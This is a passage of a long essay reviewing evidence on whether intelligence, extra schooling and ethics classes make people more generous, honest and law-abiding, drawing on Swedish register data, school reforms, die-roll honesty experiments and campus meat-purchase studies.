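In *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, the report on the project that funded the work, Elinder (2019) concludes that the associations are "likely to reflect causal relationships". That seems fair if it means only that some effect is likely. According to the 2023 paper itself, nobody has found a feasible way to estimate the causal effect of intelligence without bias.

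### Is the effect direct?

Income explains practically none of the remaining gap, even though abler men earn more and can better afford to give. Education didn't explain much either in the 2023 version, where the twin estimates barely moved when Elinder and Erixson adjusted for schooling, income, marriage and children together. Education explains more in the published version. Uppsala University quotes Erixson as saying that it "plays an important role", although most of the association remains after all the adjustments. In their abstract, Elinder and Erixson take this to suggest "a direct impact on prosocial behaviour".

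The "direct" effect is only the part that did not pass through anything the researchers measured. Higher-scoring men may give more because they read more news or have colleagues who sponsor each other's charity runs, and both would count as direct effects. Adjusting for schooling can also distort the comparison. If two brothers had equal schooling but one scored much lower, he may have worked harder to stay in school, and whatever made him work hard may also make him more likely to give.

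Even if intelligence made people give more, it could do so without changing their values. Elinder and Erixson list several theories that predict a causal link. The philosopher Peter Singer suggested in 1981 that ethical reasoning may be a by-product of the evolution of high intelligence, which is a version of the refinement answer. Another theory is that giving is a smaller sacrifice for intelligent people because they can more easily earn back what they gave away. They may also give to advertise their ability, or because they better understand that generosity brings favours in return. On these last three theories, a more intelligent person can give more than others without caring more about other people, much as Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices because it is good for business.

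The conduct recorded in the registers doesn't help much to decide between the theories. Anyone who gave $20 once in four years counted as a donor, although the association was also positive for the amount given. The registers leave out anonymous gifts, which would be the best evidence of concern for others because they do nothing for the giver's reputation. The registers also don't show who looks after a sick neighbour. Elinder and Erixson concede that less intelligent people may be just as prosocial in ways the researchers couldn't observe, and they do not claim that giving, voting or buying an eco-friendly car is mainly prosocial.

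Smaller studies of other kinds of helping have had mixed results. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes online tools for reasoning and decision-making, found almost no correlation between IQ and the amount people reported donating (0.01) or the time they reported volunteering (−0.06). In *Varieties of Young Children's Prosocial Behavior in Zambia*, by contrast, children with higher cognitive ability were more likely to help and to comfort. They were also more likely to give when giving required a real sacrifice, but not when it required little. This counts against the idea that ability goes only with kindness that requires little sacrifice. But the giving was part of a pretend game with a doll, and children with higher ability may have understood the game better.

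### When the right thing is easier to do

More intelligent people may also do more good because they find it easier to arrange. The best evidence comes from the vaccination paper, in which Elinder and colleagues followed about 750,000 Swedish men aged 42 to 59 after the COVID-19 vaccine became available to them. Among men with the highest ability scores, 80 per cent had their first dose within about 50 days. The lowest-scoring group took about 180 days to reach the same rate. As with giving and voting, the association remained strong when the researchers compared twin brothers.

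In most of Sweden, people had to book their own appointments, but the Uppsala region sent out appointments already booked. There, the lowest-scoring group reached 80 per cent in 40 days, and almost all of the gap between high and low scorers disappeared (Bäckström, 2023, *Difficult decisions led to unequal vaccination rates*). A pre-booked appointment does not make anyone care more about infecting others, so the men who would otherwise have been slow seem to have been willing enough. Mattias Öhman, one of the researchers, suggests that finding the website, choosing a time and booking it "may have been too many steps for some people".

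Vaccination protects the person who gets it and was free for these men, whereas donors give up money, so the gap in giving may not close as easily. But the Uppsala result shows that a gap can remain when twins are compared and still come almost entirely from the difficulty of the task. Donors also have to choose a charity and set up a payment. If employers offered everyone a completed donation form that needed only a signature, and less able people then gave as often as their colleagues, the present gap would be weak evidence of a difference in values.

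### What abler people say they value

Surveys measure values more directly, though people may flatter themselves. Elinder and Erixson matched the army's scores to a survey of 581 men and found that those who scored one standard deviation higher rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic. Test scores therefore account for about 2 per cent of the variation in self-rated altruism. The survey's privacy terms prevented the researchers from checking whether the men who called themselves altruistic were the ones who gave.

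Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates found nearly the opposite in Britain. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, describes their two studies, which used a questionnaire about six "moral foundations": care, equality, proportionality (roughly, that people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. In the first, 463 people answered the questionnaire and took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks later. In the second, for which Zakharin and Bates registered their hypotheses in advance, 857 other people did both in one session.

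In both studies, more intelligent people endorsed all six moral foundations less strongly, by similar, modest amounts. This didn't fit the hypothesis that they would care more about harm and equality and less about loyalty, authority and purity, as one might expect if reasoning made people more impartial. The finding looks like evidence for the erosion answer. Zakharin and Bates suggest that analytic thinking may weaken the quick emotional reactions that moral intuitions depend on.

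A less dramatic explanation is that more intelligent people are less inclined to agree strongly with any statement. Someone who hesitates to say that a sentence describes him extremely well will score lower on both care and purity. Hedrih (2024), in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, reports on a survey of more than 15,000 Australians in which the more intelligent put more weight on benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people) and less on security, tradition and conformity. Researchers often score such surveys by comparing each answer with the person's own average. If they did so here, a general reluctance to agree would cancel out, which could explain why the Australian results look more like a refinement of moral values and the British ones more like an erosion of them.

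Intelligence does not seem to lead people towards any particular moral theory. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) gave 675 people dilemmas in which they could harm one person to save several. Intelligence had practically no correlation (−0.02) with choosing the best overall outcome.

Even if the British result is right and abler people do care slightly less about others, they could still give more if they find more effective charities or find it easier to give. Suppose a person donates £10 whenever the good he expects it to do, multiplied by the weight he gives to other people's welfare, exceeds £10 plus the trouble of arranging it. Tom gives others' welfare a weight of 0.30, expects his £10 to do £60 of good, and would pay £9 to avoid the trouble. The gift is worth £18 to him and would cost him £19, so he doesn't give. His abler brother gives others' welfare a weight of only 0.27,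 but he has found a charity that does £80 of good with £10, and he can set up the payment in a minute, which he counts as £4 of trouble. The gift is worth £21.60 to him and costs £14, so he gives.

Empathy may be another link, one that combines competence with values. PsyPost's *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* describes a study in which more intelligent people reported more prosocial behaviour, apparently in part because they were better at taking other people's perspectives and felt more concern for them. Perspective-taking is a skill that swindlers also need, while concern is much closer to a value. The participants rated themselves, so the study can't show whether the more intelligent ones felt more concern or only described themselves as more considerate.

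### Trust depends on where people grew up

The relation between intelligence and trust, at least, depends a good deal on a person's childhood, whereas if intelligence refined people's values, it should do so in more or less any surroundings. Dawson (2026), in *What Childhood Leaves Behind*, studied 24,140 adults in a representative British survey. Petrova (2026) explains in *Intelligence makes people more trusting, but early hardship cuts this benefit* that participants said whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful, with "it depends" as a third option. They also took five short tests, such as recalling words after a delay and naming as many animals as they could in a minute.

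Dawson found that abler people trusted others more, but this link was only about half as strong among people who had disadvantaged childhoods. Adjusting for their present circumstances did not remove the difference. People with disadvantaged childhoods also trusted others less overall. Dawson counted a childhood as disadvantaged if at least two of these were true by the age of 14: the child did not live with two parents, the parents had no qualifications, the parents were unemployed, or the parents worked in routine, low-status jobs. Dawson also found that the link between mathematical skill and trust was weaker in poorer countries than in rich ones.

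Trust is a belief about how other people will behave, and its accuracy depends on the people around you. A clever child in a safe neighbourhood can work out that most strangers are reliable, while an equally clever child in a rougher one may correctly conclude that many aren't. The first child will find it easier to cooperate with strangers later. Dawson also suggests that early stress and anxiety may limit how people use their abilities in social life. His data can't separate these explanations because he measured ability in adulthood, after childhood had already affected it.

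The British result is also a reason for caution about the Swedish one. People who expect others to pay taxes honestly and charities to spend money properly have more reason to contribute themselves. The link between intelligence and giving might be weaker in a country where charities often steal donations.

### Why abler people commit fewer recorded crimes

People can also treat others well by not harming them. Elinder and Erixson cite Heckman, Stixrud and Urzua (2006) and Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) for the finding that less intelligent people are more likely to commit crimes. Frisell and his co-authors used the same Swedish enlistment scores. This may not be further evidence that intelligence improves values, because the role of values in crime is hard to isolate.

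The shopkeeper's inequality, *g* > *pL* + *c*, applies to crime as well. A more intelligent person may have different values and so a higher *c*, which means he would mind committing the crime more even if nobody ever knew. But he may also foresee more clearly that a conviction will follow him for years, which makes his estimate of *L* more accurate. If he can earn a good living legally, a stolen phone adds less to his comfort, which lowers *g*, and he has a better job to lose, which raises *L*.

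The last possibility is that the more intelligent man commits crimes but gets away with them. Suppose that 4 per cent of people in each of two groups commit a crime, and that half of the offenders in the less intelligent group are convicted but only a quarter in the more intelligent one. The conviction rates will be 2 per cent and 1 per cent, so the more intelligent group will look half as likely to commit crimes, although both groups offended at the same rate. Comparing brothers would control for their shared upbringing, but the more intelligent brother would still be likely to have better prospects, more foresight and more skill at hiding his crimes.

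These explanations don't apply equally to every crime. Escaping detection could matter much more for fraud than for a fight in front of witnesses. Better legal options are also a poor explanation for most fights, because people rarely fight for money. A man who punches someone in anger usually loses far more than he gains, just as the less able players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma gave up long-run earnings for two extra points. Poor foresight or weak self-control therefore seems likely to help explain violent crime. Differences in concern for the victim may also contribute, but we can't tell from crime figures alone.

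### Lies that nobody can detect

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) introduced the private die roll in *Lies in Disguise*. It removes the risk of getting caught, so only the gain and a person's dislike of lying should affect whether they lie.

Ruffle and Tobol (2016), in *Clever enough to tell the truth*, had 427 Israeli soldiers roll a die and let them leave their base half an hour earlier on Thursday afternoon for every point they reported. A soldier who rolled a one and reported a six gained two and a half hours. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance assessment were more honest on average. Ruffle and Tobol then repeated the experiment in a shopping mall with 156 civilians, whom they paid in cash. According to The Independent's *Unusual test reveals how smart you are*, reporting a six earned about $15, on top of $5 for taking part. Two measures of cognitive ability again predicted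 honesty, but people's answers to questions about how honest they were did not.

This is some of the best evidence that intelligence is associated with better values, because neither skill at escaping detection nor fear of punishment should affect the result. It also counts against the erosion answer, since we would expect clever people who had argued themselves out of ordinary morality to take the extra hours.

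But the gain may not have been equal for everyone. If high-scoring soldiers had more interesting postings, they may have been in less of a hurry to get home. Cash would similarly tempt a poorer person more, though IZA's *Are you clever enough to tell the truth*, a summary by the institute that circulated the paper, says that economic background did not explain who lied. Some soldiers may also have doubted that the army would let a suspicious number pass. An honest roll can be anything from one to six, so most of the difference between two soldiers' reports is luck. For that reason, a sample of 583 people is not large for measuring how strongly ability and honesty are related.

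The abler soldiers may also have disliked lying no more than the others but been better at resisting the temptation. Experiments that make it harder for people to think can help test this. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) combined 73 such studies, with 12,711 participants. Depending on the study, participants had to answer quickly, remember a long number, do something tiring first or miss sleep. The paper compared how many of them lied for their own gain with how many did so under normal conditions.

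When the lie harmed nobody in particular, such as when it used up the experimenters' budget, people whose thinking was disrupted had 46 per cent higher odds of lying. If 40 per cent of people would normally lie, about 49 per cent would lie when their thinking was disrupted. When the lie harmed an identifiable person, such as another participant, the disruption made no detectable difference. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people have a selfish impulse to lie and a kindly impulse not to hurt anyone, and that the two cancel out when people can picture a victim.

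The results varied a lot between studies, and only 16 of the comparisons involved an identifiable victim, so the contrast is tentative. The studies most often interfered with people's thinking by tiring them out beforehand, and psychologists have since disputed how well that works. The studies also changed how much people could think and did not compare people of different intelligence. Still, their results are consistent with Ruffle and Tobol's, because the soldiers' lies harmed nobody in particular either, and more intelligent people may find it easier to stop and think.

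A short deadline is unlikely to change what people value for its own sake. If they lie more under one, they have probably failed to act on a value they still hold, just as the less able players in the repeated games failed to carry out their own plans. Ruffle and Tobol's more able soldiers may therefore have been more honest because they valued honesty more, or because they remembered in time that they valued it. A study could test this by asking every soldier to think about his answer for a few minutes before reporting the roll. If the less able soldiers then became as honest as the others, the original gap would have been due to self-control.

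## Does more schooling make people more prosocial?

*Does Education Foster Civic-Minded Citizens?* (Almén, Elinder and colleagues, 2025) found that Swedes born between 1943 and 1954 were more likely to give to charity, vote and donate blood if they had stayed longer in education. Each extra year of schooling was associated with a 3.52 percentage point higher rate of giving and a 2.47 point higher rate of voting. On that basis, someone with sixteen years of education is about 25 points more likely to give than someone with nine. The difference for blood donation was 0.20 points per year of schooling, but only about 5 per cent of the group donated between the ages of 57 and 62.

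But bright or patient children may stay at school longer, and perhaps they would have become generous adults anyway. The father's education explains little of the gradient for giving, which is almost as steep among people whose fathers had only primary schooling (3.26 points) as among the rest (3.72). Almén and colleagues also point out that civic engagement fell in many Western countries while education levels rose, which would be surprising if schooling strongly increased civic engagement.

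### A reform that reached some places first

Until the mid-twentieth century, Swedish children had to attend school for seven years, or eight in some places, and abler pupils moved to separate schools partway through. In 1949, municipalities began to replace this system with a nine-year school that kept all pupils together. Fourteen municipalities started in the first year, and the rest of the thousand or so followed over the next two decades. About 7 per cent of children born in 1943 went through the new system, compared with about 85 per cent of those born in 1954.

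Politicians wanted the new schools to produce better citizens as well as better-educated ones. A national curriculum introduced social science and stressed critical inquiry, democracy and solidarity with people outside one's own family and country. Citizenship lessons had previously focused on Christian ethics, patriotism and duty.

Almén and colleagues worked out which school system 1.26 million people had gone through from their year of birth and where they lived in 1960. They compared changes between birth years in different municipalities. Suppose one town opens the new school to children born in 1948 while another town waits. If the share of donors rises by 3 percentage points between the 1947 and 1948 births in the first town and by 2 in the second, the estimated effect is 1 percentage point. The estimate would be misleading if the reforming towns had been changing in other ways, for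 example by attracting richer families. Almén and colleagues found no sign of this in parents' education and income, the quality of their homes or whether they owned a car.

The new study, whose researchers included Elinder and Erixson, counts donors in the same way as their earlier study of intelligence. It measures turnout using the electoral rolls from seven Swedish and European votes between 1970 and 2019. None of this relies on people's own reports of their behavior.

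### Setting the reform against the gradient

The reform added only about 0.28 of a year to the average person's schooling, because many children would have stayed in school for at least nine years anyway. If the gradient were entirely causal, giving should have risen by 0.99 percentage points (0.28 × 3.52), but it fell by 0.535 points.

The standard error of that estimate is 0.228 points, a measure of how far chance alone might typically move it. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.98 to −0.09. The table gives the same comparison for the other kinds of conduct, in percentage points. The second row covers only people whose fathers had no more than primary schooling. The reform gave this group 0.38 of a year of extra education, more than the average.

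| Conduct | Gradient per year | Change if the gradient were causal | Measured change | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity, everyone | 3.52 | +0.99 | −0.54 | −0.98 to −0.09 |
| Gave to charity, less educated fathers | 3.26 | +1.24 | −0.17 | −0.67 to +0.33 |
| Voted (share of elections) | 2.47 | +0.69 | +0.07 | −0.09 to +0.23 |
| Donated blood, aged 57–62 | 0.20 | +0.06 | −0.12 | −0.26 to +0.02 |

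For giving and voting, the gradient implies a change far outside the interval. This is still true with an older method of counting years of schooling, by which the reform added only 0.18 of a year and the gradient implies a 0.63-point rise in giving.

Whether giving fell at all is less certain. When Almén and colleagues tried three newer statistical methods, designed for reforms that reach different places at different times, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.31 and 0.49 points. Two of the three estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero, but all three methods ruled out a rise of close to a whole point.

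### Test scores, classmates and the curriculum

Schooling could also affect giving by making people more intelligent. Lager, Seblova and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive and emotional outcomes after prolonged education*, compared the army test results of 320,182 Swedish boys born between 1951 and 1958, some of whom had attended the new schools and some the old. The reform raised scores by an average of 0.75 IQ points, or 0.05 of a standard deviation.

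In Elinder and Erixson's comparison of twins, giving was 4.7 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of intelligence. If the boys' gain of 0.05 standard deviations worked the same way, the reform should have raised giving by 0.05 × 4.7, or about 0.24 points, roughly one extra donor among 425 people. A similar Norwegian reform seems to have had a larger effect on test scores, 3.7 IQ points per year of schooling, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*. Even at that rate, 0.28 of a year would add only about one IQ point and raise giving by about 0.32 points.

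The main interval for giving, −0.98 to −0.09, excludes these small rises too, although the interval from one of the newer methods just reaches 0.24. The twin estimate could still be right, because it concerns a difference in intelligence with much else held equal, whereas the reform also changed what children learned and who their classmates were. If higher scores raised giving by 0.24 points, the other changes would have had to lower it by only 0.77 points, or about one person in 130, to produce the measured fall. A gain in test scores from an extra year of lessons also may not have the same effects as differences in ability between brothers.

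The other changes did affect the boys. Army psychologists also rated each boy's emotional control, or how calmly and efficiently he responded to stress. Lager and colleagues found that the reform lowered these ratings by 0.50 points, on the same scale as IQ. Sons of senior white-collar workers lost about 1.2 points, though the reform gave them only 0.16 of a year more schooling. Farmers' sons gained 0.70 of a year and showed no detectable loss. Extra time at school is therefore very unlikely to explain the lower ratings. Fischer et al. (2021), in *Education and health*, connect them with the change in classmates, since many of the better-off boys would have gone to selective schools under the old system.

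Perhaps the extra schooling did make people more generous, but the new curriculum or classmates cancelled out the effect. Comparing people by their fathers' education gives a rough test, because both groups got the new lessons and mixed classes but only one got much more schooling. Giving fell by 0.87 points among people with better-educated fathers, who gained 0.10 of a year of schooling, and by 0.17 points among the others, who gained 0.38. If the other changes affected both groups equally, the additional 0.28 of a year raised giving by 0.70 points. That is 2.5 points for a full year, which is not far below the gradient.

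However, the same calculation implies that a year of schooling lowers voter turnout by 0.9 points and blood donation by 1.5 points. It would be strange if schooling made people more willing to give money but less willing to give blood. The estimate for giving money is also very imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.4 to 5.4. Better-off children also lost their selective schools, which most of the others would never have attended, so the assumption of equal effects is doubtful. It seems more likely that the gradient mostly reflects the kind of people who stay at school.

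### Fewer convictions from the same reform

The Swedish reform did reduce criminal convictions. Hjalmarsson, Holmlund and Lindquist (2011), in *The Effect of Education on Criminal Convictions and Incarceration*, matched it to more than thirty years of court records. They estimated that an additional year of schooling lowered a man's chance of having a conviction by 2.4 percentage points, or 7.5 per cent, and his chance of a prison sentence by 1.1 points, or 16 per cent. It lowered a woman's chance of a conviction by 1 point. These figures come from a working paper that used a quarter of the population. The published version (Hjalmarsson, Holmlund and Lindquist, 2015), which used a 70 per cent sample, also found that schooling reduced men's convictions.

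Like more intelligent people, those with more schooling may commit fewer crimes only because they have more to lose. For example, a man might be able to make £500 from a burglary, with a one in ten chance of a conviction that would lose him his job. If the job is worth £4,000 more to him than whatever he could get with a criminal record, his expected loss is £400, so he breaks in. If another year at school had got him a job worth £6,000 more than that alternative, his expected loss would be £600, and he would stay at home. The extra year would have deterred him without making him object to burglary or giving him a new reason to give to charity.

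Earlier research by Meghir and Palme on the same reform supports the first step of this explanation. They found that the reform raised earnings at around age 40 by 1.4 per cent, and that the benefit went to people whose fathers had little education. Hjalmarsson and colleagues mention two other possible causes. School may teach people patience, so that they give more weight to a prison sentence years away, and it may give them law-abiding friends.

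Violent convictions among men fell by 13 per cent per year of schooling and property convictions by 10 per cent, although better job prospects would explain a fall in theft more easily than a fall in assault. Lager and colleagues found lower emotional control after the reform, which counts against greater self-control as the explanation for the fall in violence. A man with a good job may still avoid fights because he has more to lose, or he may spend his evenings among people who don't fight. He may also have come to care more about not hurting anyone. The flat figures for giving don't rule this out, because reluctance to harm people is different from willingness to give them money.

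The crime estimates share a weakness with the giving estimates. To calculate the effect per year of schooling, Hjalmarsson and colleagues had to assume that the reform changed crime only by lengthening education. But the new curriculum or classmates could also have reduced crime, just as they could have reduced giving.

Schooling sometimes reduces crime simply because teenagers in a classroom have fewer chances to steal. *Education and criminal behavior* (2015) examined a later Swedish reform that made education longer and more general. Property crime fell, but mainly in the third year after pupils enrolled, and violent crime did not fall significantly. Time in class cannot fully explain the effect of the earlier reform, because Hjalmarsson and colleagues also found fewer convictions among men in their forties.

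### Civic conduct in other countries

Sweden might be unusual, so Almén and colleagues also used surveys to examine twelve reforms in eleven other European countries. They compared people just young enough for the longer schooling with people just too old for it. In the younger group, turnout was 1.2 points higher in national elections and 1.7 points lower in European elections, and giving was 3.4 points higher. Chance could account for each of these differences.

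Almén and colleagues take this as evidence that the Swedish result holds elsewhere, but the surveys are too small to support that firmly. The interval for giving runs from about −1.3 to 8.2 points, so it includes both no effect and quite a large one. Blood donation was 7.4 points higher across all the countries with data, but 1.6 points lower in the four where the reforms had clearly lengthened schooling. If extra schooling were the cause, the increase should have been larger in those four countries. The best support comes from Siedler (2010), a study of a German reform. According to Almén and colleagues, it found an effect on voting of almost exactly zero, with slightly better precision than theirs.

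Two earlier papers were more encouraging. *Are there civic returns to education?* (Dee, 2004) used the fact that Americans who grow up near a community college are more likely to attend one. *Does education improve citizenship?* (Milligan, Moretti and Oreopoulos, 2004) studied the United States and Britain. According to Almén and colleagues, both found that education improved some measures of civic engagement, though the results on voting differed between countries.

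Both studies relied on surveys, and educated people who know they ought to have voted may say they did when they didn't. Americans also usually have to register before they can vote, while Swedish authorities register citizens automatically. Schooling could therefore raise turnout in America by making the paperwork easier, much as clever Swedes got vaccinated sooner where they had to book their own appointments.

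More schooling may even reduce the time people spend volunteering. Turkey extended compulsory education from five years to eight in 1997. Akar, Akyol and Okten (2019), in *Education and Prosocial Behavior*, used a time-use survey from 2014 and 2015 to compare people born before and after 1986, the cut-off for the new law. More educated men did more for others, as usual. But men who completed eight years because of the law spent an estimated 779 fewer minutes volunteering and helping over four weeks, or about 28 fewer minutes a day. Akar and colleagues found no significant effect on women.

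The estimate is so large partly because the law changed the schooling of only about one man in eight. The average difference between the older and younger men would be about 100 minutes over four weeks, and the method attributes all of it to those men. It therefore also multiplies the effect of any other difference between the age groups by about eight. Akar and colleagues report that the result held when they varied the range of birth years and their other assumptions.

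Akar and colleagues think the main reason is work. Schooling raised men's wages and hours, so an afternoon spent helping a neighbour meant giving up more pay. The fall in time spent helping was larger among men with jobs (889 minutes), and only 32 per cent of Turkish women were in the labour force. On this explanation, schooling would change men's conduct without changing their values. But the same men spent 370 minutes more on leisure and sport, so they weren't simply short of time. Akar and colleagues suggest that school may have made them more individualistic. The men may also have had more money for sport. The survey doesn't settle which explanation is right, and time diaries can't show whether the men gave money instead.

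Akar and colleagues cite other studies with similar results. Gibson (2001) found that better-educated twins volunteered less than their co-twins. Krekel (2017) studied a German reform that fitted the same teaching into one fewer year, lengthening the school week by an eighth. The share of pupils who volunteered at least monthly fell by about 19 per cent. Dee's estimate for volunteering was also negative, though small and not statistically significant. Lack of time cannot explain the Swedish results on giving, since a donation takes only a few minutes.

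### Kinder opinions

Longer schooling seems to change what people say about outsiders more than how much they help them. Cavaille and Marshall (2019), in *Education and anti-immigration attitudes*, pooled data from six European reforms that clearly lengthened education, including the Swedish one. People who had to stay at school longer were less opposed to immigration decades later and felt less close to far-right parties.

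This could be a real widening of concern, as the refinement answer predicts. But people with more education also compete less with immigrants for jobs, and they may know better which answers sound respectable. The Swedish register is a useful comparison because Almén and colleagues could see which charities people supported, and giving to foreign aid takes money, while opposing immigration less is free. The new curriculum had taught solidarity across borders, yet the share of people who gave to foreign aid fell by 0.40 points, with a standard error of 0.17.

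Schooling may also alter traits that affect how people treat each other. In *The Effect of Compulsory Education on Non-Cognitive Skills*, Entorf and Dohmen (2025) studied five compulsory schooling reforms in Ghana, Colombia, Vietnam and Bolivia, using interviews with people in towns and cities. Those who had to attend school longer showed less hostile attribution bias, the tendency to assume that someone who has harmed you meant to. They were also more open to new experiences and more inclined to think through consequences and alternatives. But they were less patient, less persevering and less emotionally stable.

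A person who sees fewer insults probably gets into fewer fights, even if he cares no more about others than before. The loss of patience fits poorly with the idea that school cuts crime by making people look further ahead. Entorf and Dohmen note that other researchers have found mixed effects on patience, with gains mainly in richer countries. The fall in emotional stability resembles what Lager and colleagues found in Sweden, in very different schools. None of these results is a measure of conduct, so Entorf and Dohmen cannot say whether the more trusting interpretations led anyone to help or share.

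### Genes, siblings and university

If compulsory schooling does little for generosity, something else must explain why more educated people tend to be more generous. *Learning to give* (2026) examined whether genes are part of the explanation, using data on people in Wisconsin and their siblings. Each person received a single score combining many small genetic differences associated with longer education. People with higher scores were more likely to give blood, donate to charity or volunteer, but the score explained only about 2 per cent of the variation. It had no clear relation to informal helping, such as doing a favour for a neighbour.

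The link between genes and giving shrank substantially when the researchers took account of how much education people had completed. Perhaps these genes lead people to study longer, and studying makes them give. Or the genes may affect some trait, such as persistence, that helps people both to finish a degree and to give blood every few months. The environment that siblings shared accounted for about a quarter of the association between education and these formal kinds of helping. Most of the association therefore exists even between siblings, but a sibling who chooses to study longer differs from one who doesn't. The association doesn't appear when a law keeps both kinds of children at school.

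Siblings also differ in whether they go to university, and the school reforms provide very little evidence about the effects of that. Almén and colleagues found that the Swedish reform had no effect on the number of people who earned a degree. It mostly gave an extra year or two of school to teenagers who would otherwise have left at 14 or 15. Three years of chosen study at 20 could affect people quite differently, through the subject, new friends or a move to another city. University could also make people worse. Entorf and Dohmen cite a study by Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), which found that attending a selective college made men less conscientious.

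Dee's community college study comes closest to a test, but it relies on survey answers. To find out whether university makes people more generous, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, and look both groups up in a register of gifts twenty years later.

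## Does it matter what people are taught?

An extra year of compulsory schooling adds hundreds of lessons, but hardly any concern giving blood or money. Perhaps teaching changes conduct only when it deals with that conduct. Researchers have tested this with ethics classes and a professional exam. They have also studied whether some teaching makes people treat others worse, and whether the people students spend time with affect their conduct.

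### A class on eating meat

For a long time there was very little evidence on whether ethics classes change what students do. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed two laboratory studies of honesty and two economics studies of donations to student charities. The four studies suggested no overall effect, but he thought the research was too limited to support a conclusion.

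Schwitzgebel later ran an experiment with two philosophers, Cokelet and Singer, who disagreed with him about how it would turn out (*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, 2020). Cokelet and Singer predicted that students who studied the case against eating meat would buy less of it. Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable change, because ethics professors condemn meat-eating more than their colleagues do but report eating about as much meat. The three chose to study meat partly because most philosophers who write about it think people should eat less factory-farmed meat, so good teaching should push students in one direction. Students can also act on that conclusion at their next lunch, and till records show what they buy.

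The experiment involved 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied charity. The meat groups read ten pages by James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of farmed animals. They discussed the article for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional film with footage from factory farms. The charity groups read an article by Singer, who argues that people shouldn't spend money on luxuries when it could save a life. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for the 495 students who had paid with their student cards. Nobody had told the students that their receipts would be examined, so they had no reason to change their orders to please the researchers.

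All the teaching assistants who led the meat groups were vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic, so perhaps their example or the film persuaded the students. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer therefore used mostly meat-eating assistants and showed the film to only about half of the groups. All 730 students in this study read Rachels. The researchers had receipts for 113 of them and compared these with receipts from 226 students who had not taken the courses.

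The table shows the percentage of purchases that contained meat. Purchases of $4.99 or more are more likely to be meals.

| Group | All purchases, before | All purchases, after | $4.99 or more, before | $4.99 or more, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, charity class | 27.9 | 28.7 | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| First study, meat class | 28.1 | 24.8 | 51.6 | 45.3 |
| Second study, no class | 30.7 | 30.4 | 52.0 | 53.0 |
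| Second study, meat class without film | 29.8 | 25.1 | 50.0 | 46.8 |
| Second study, meat class with film | 29.6 | 20.9 | 51.4 | 36.7 |

Hardly anyone became a vegetarian. In the first study, only two of the students with enough receipts to judge were clearly vegetarian after the class, and one of them had bought no meat before it either. Most of the fall in meat purchases seems to come from many students buying meat a little less often. Some students may have replaced a burger with crisps and an expensive coffee, which the receipts don't always distinguish from a meal.

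In one part of the first study, students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and about 90 per cent of those who used it bought meat, whichever class they had attended. This is weak evidence against an effect, because 373 vouchers are far too few to detect an effect of the size found in the receipts. In the receipts, the class multiplied the odds of buying meat by 0.78, which would lower a rate of 90 per cent only to about 87.5 per cent.

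The film may have helped, but the second study was too small to show it. Across all purchases, meat's share fell 4 percentage points more with the film than without it (95 per cent interval roughly −2.5 to 10.5). The assistants' own diet made no visible difference. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases among students with vegetarian assistants and from 28 to 23 per cent among those with meat-eating ones.

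Neither study was a perfect experiment. In the first, the researchers could not fully control who joined which group, and the second compared philosophy students with students who had chosen other courses. But the groups bought meat at nearly the same rate beforehand, and the second study confirmed a prediction registered in advance. A real effect seems much more likely than not, at least among Californian students.

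### What changed in the students?

The class changed opinions too. In the first study, 43 per cent of the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity groups. In the second, agreement rose from 37 to 54 per cent.

Students who held the new opinions bought only slightly less meat than those who did not, which suggests that the opinions did not cause the new conduct. In the first study, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical had a correlation of −0.13 with the share of purchases that contained meat, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation. In the second, even among students who said they would eat almost no factory-farmed meat for a month, 17 per cent of purchases contained meat, compared with 26 per cent among the others.

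Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that a class can also change what students eat without changing their opinions. A student who already thought eating meat was wrong may have made a definite plan for the first time, such as ordering the vegetarian option the next day. Another may have found ham less appetising.

Students also seem to influence one another. Near the end of each class in the second study, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39 per cent did. The rate ranged from 5 per cent in one group to 79 per cent in another. One assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

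This could all have happened without a change in what students want for its own sake. Few people are indifferent to an animal in pain, and the article may only have led students to connect a concern they already had with what they ate for lunch.

The charity groups show that a moral argument can fail, or even backfire. Students who had read Singer's article were less likely than the meat groups to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries (an average of −0.33 versus 0.04, on a scale from −3 to +3). Perhaps they resented the criticism, or perhaps they now understood how much Singer was asking, since he counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. People can easily skip meat at one lunch and eat it at the next, but an argument that condemns most of their spending may seem too demanding to act on at all.

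### Does the effect last?

The receipts in the two Riverside studies cover only several weeks to a few months after the class, but a trial at Occidental College in Los Angeles followed students for longer. Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas-Bustamante (2017), in *Environmental Awareness and Consumer Behavior*, registered a plan to have students in randomly chosen courses hear a 50-minute talk on meat and climate change, and then to track what the students bought in the cafeteria.

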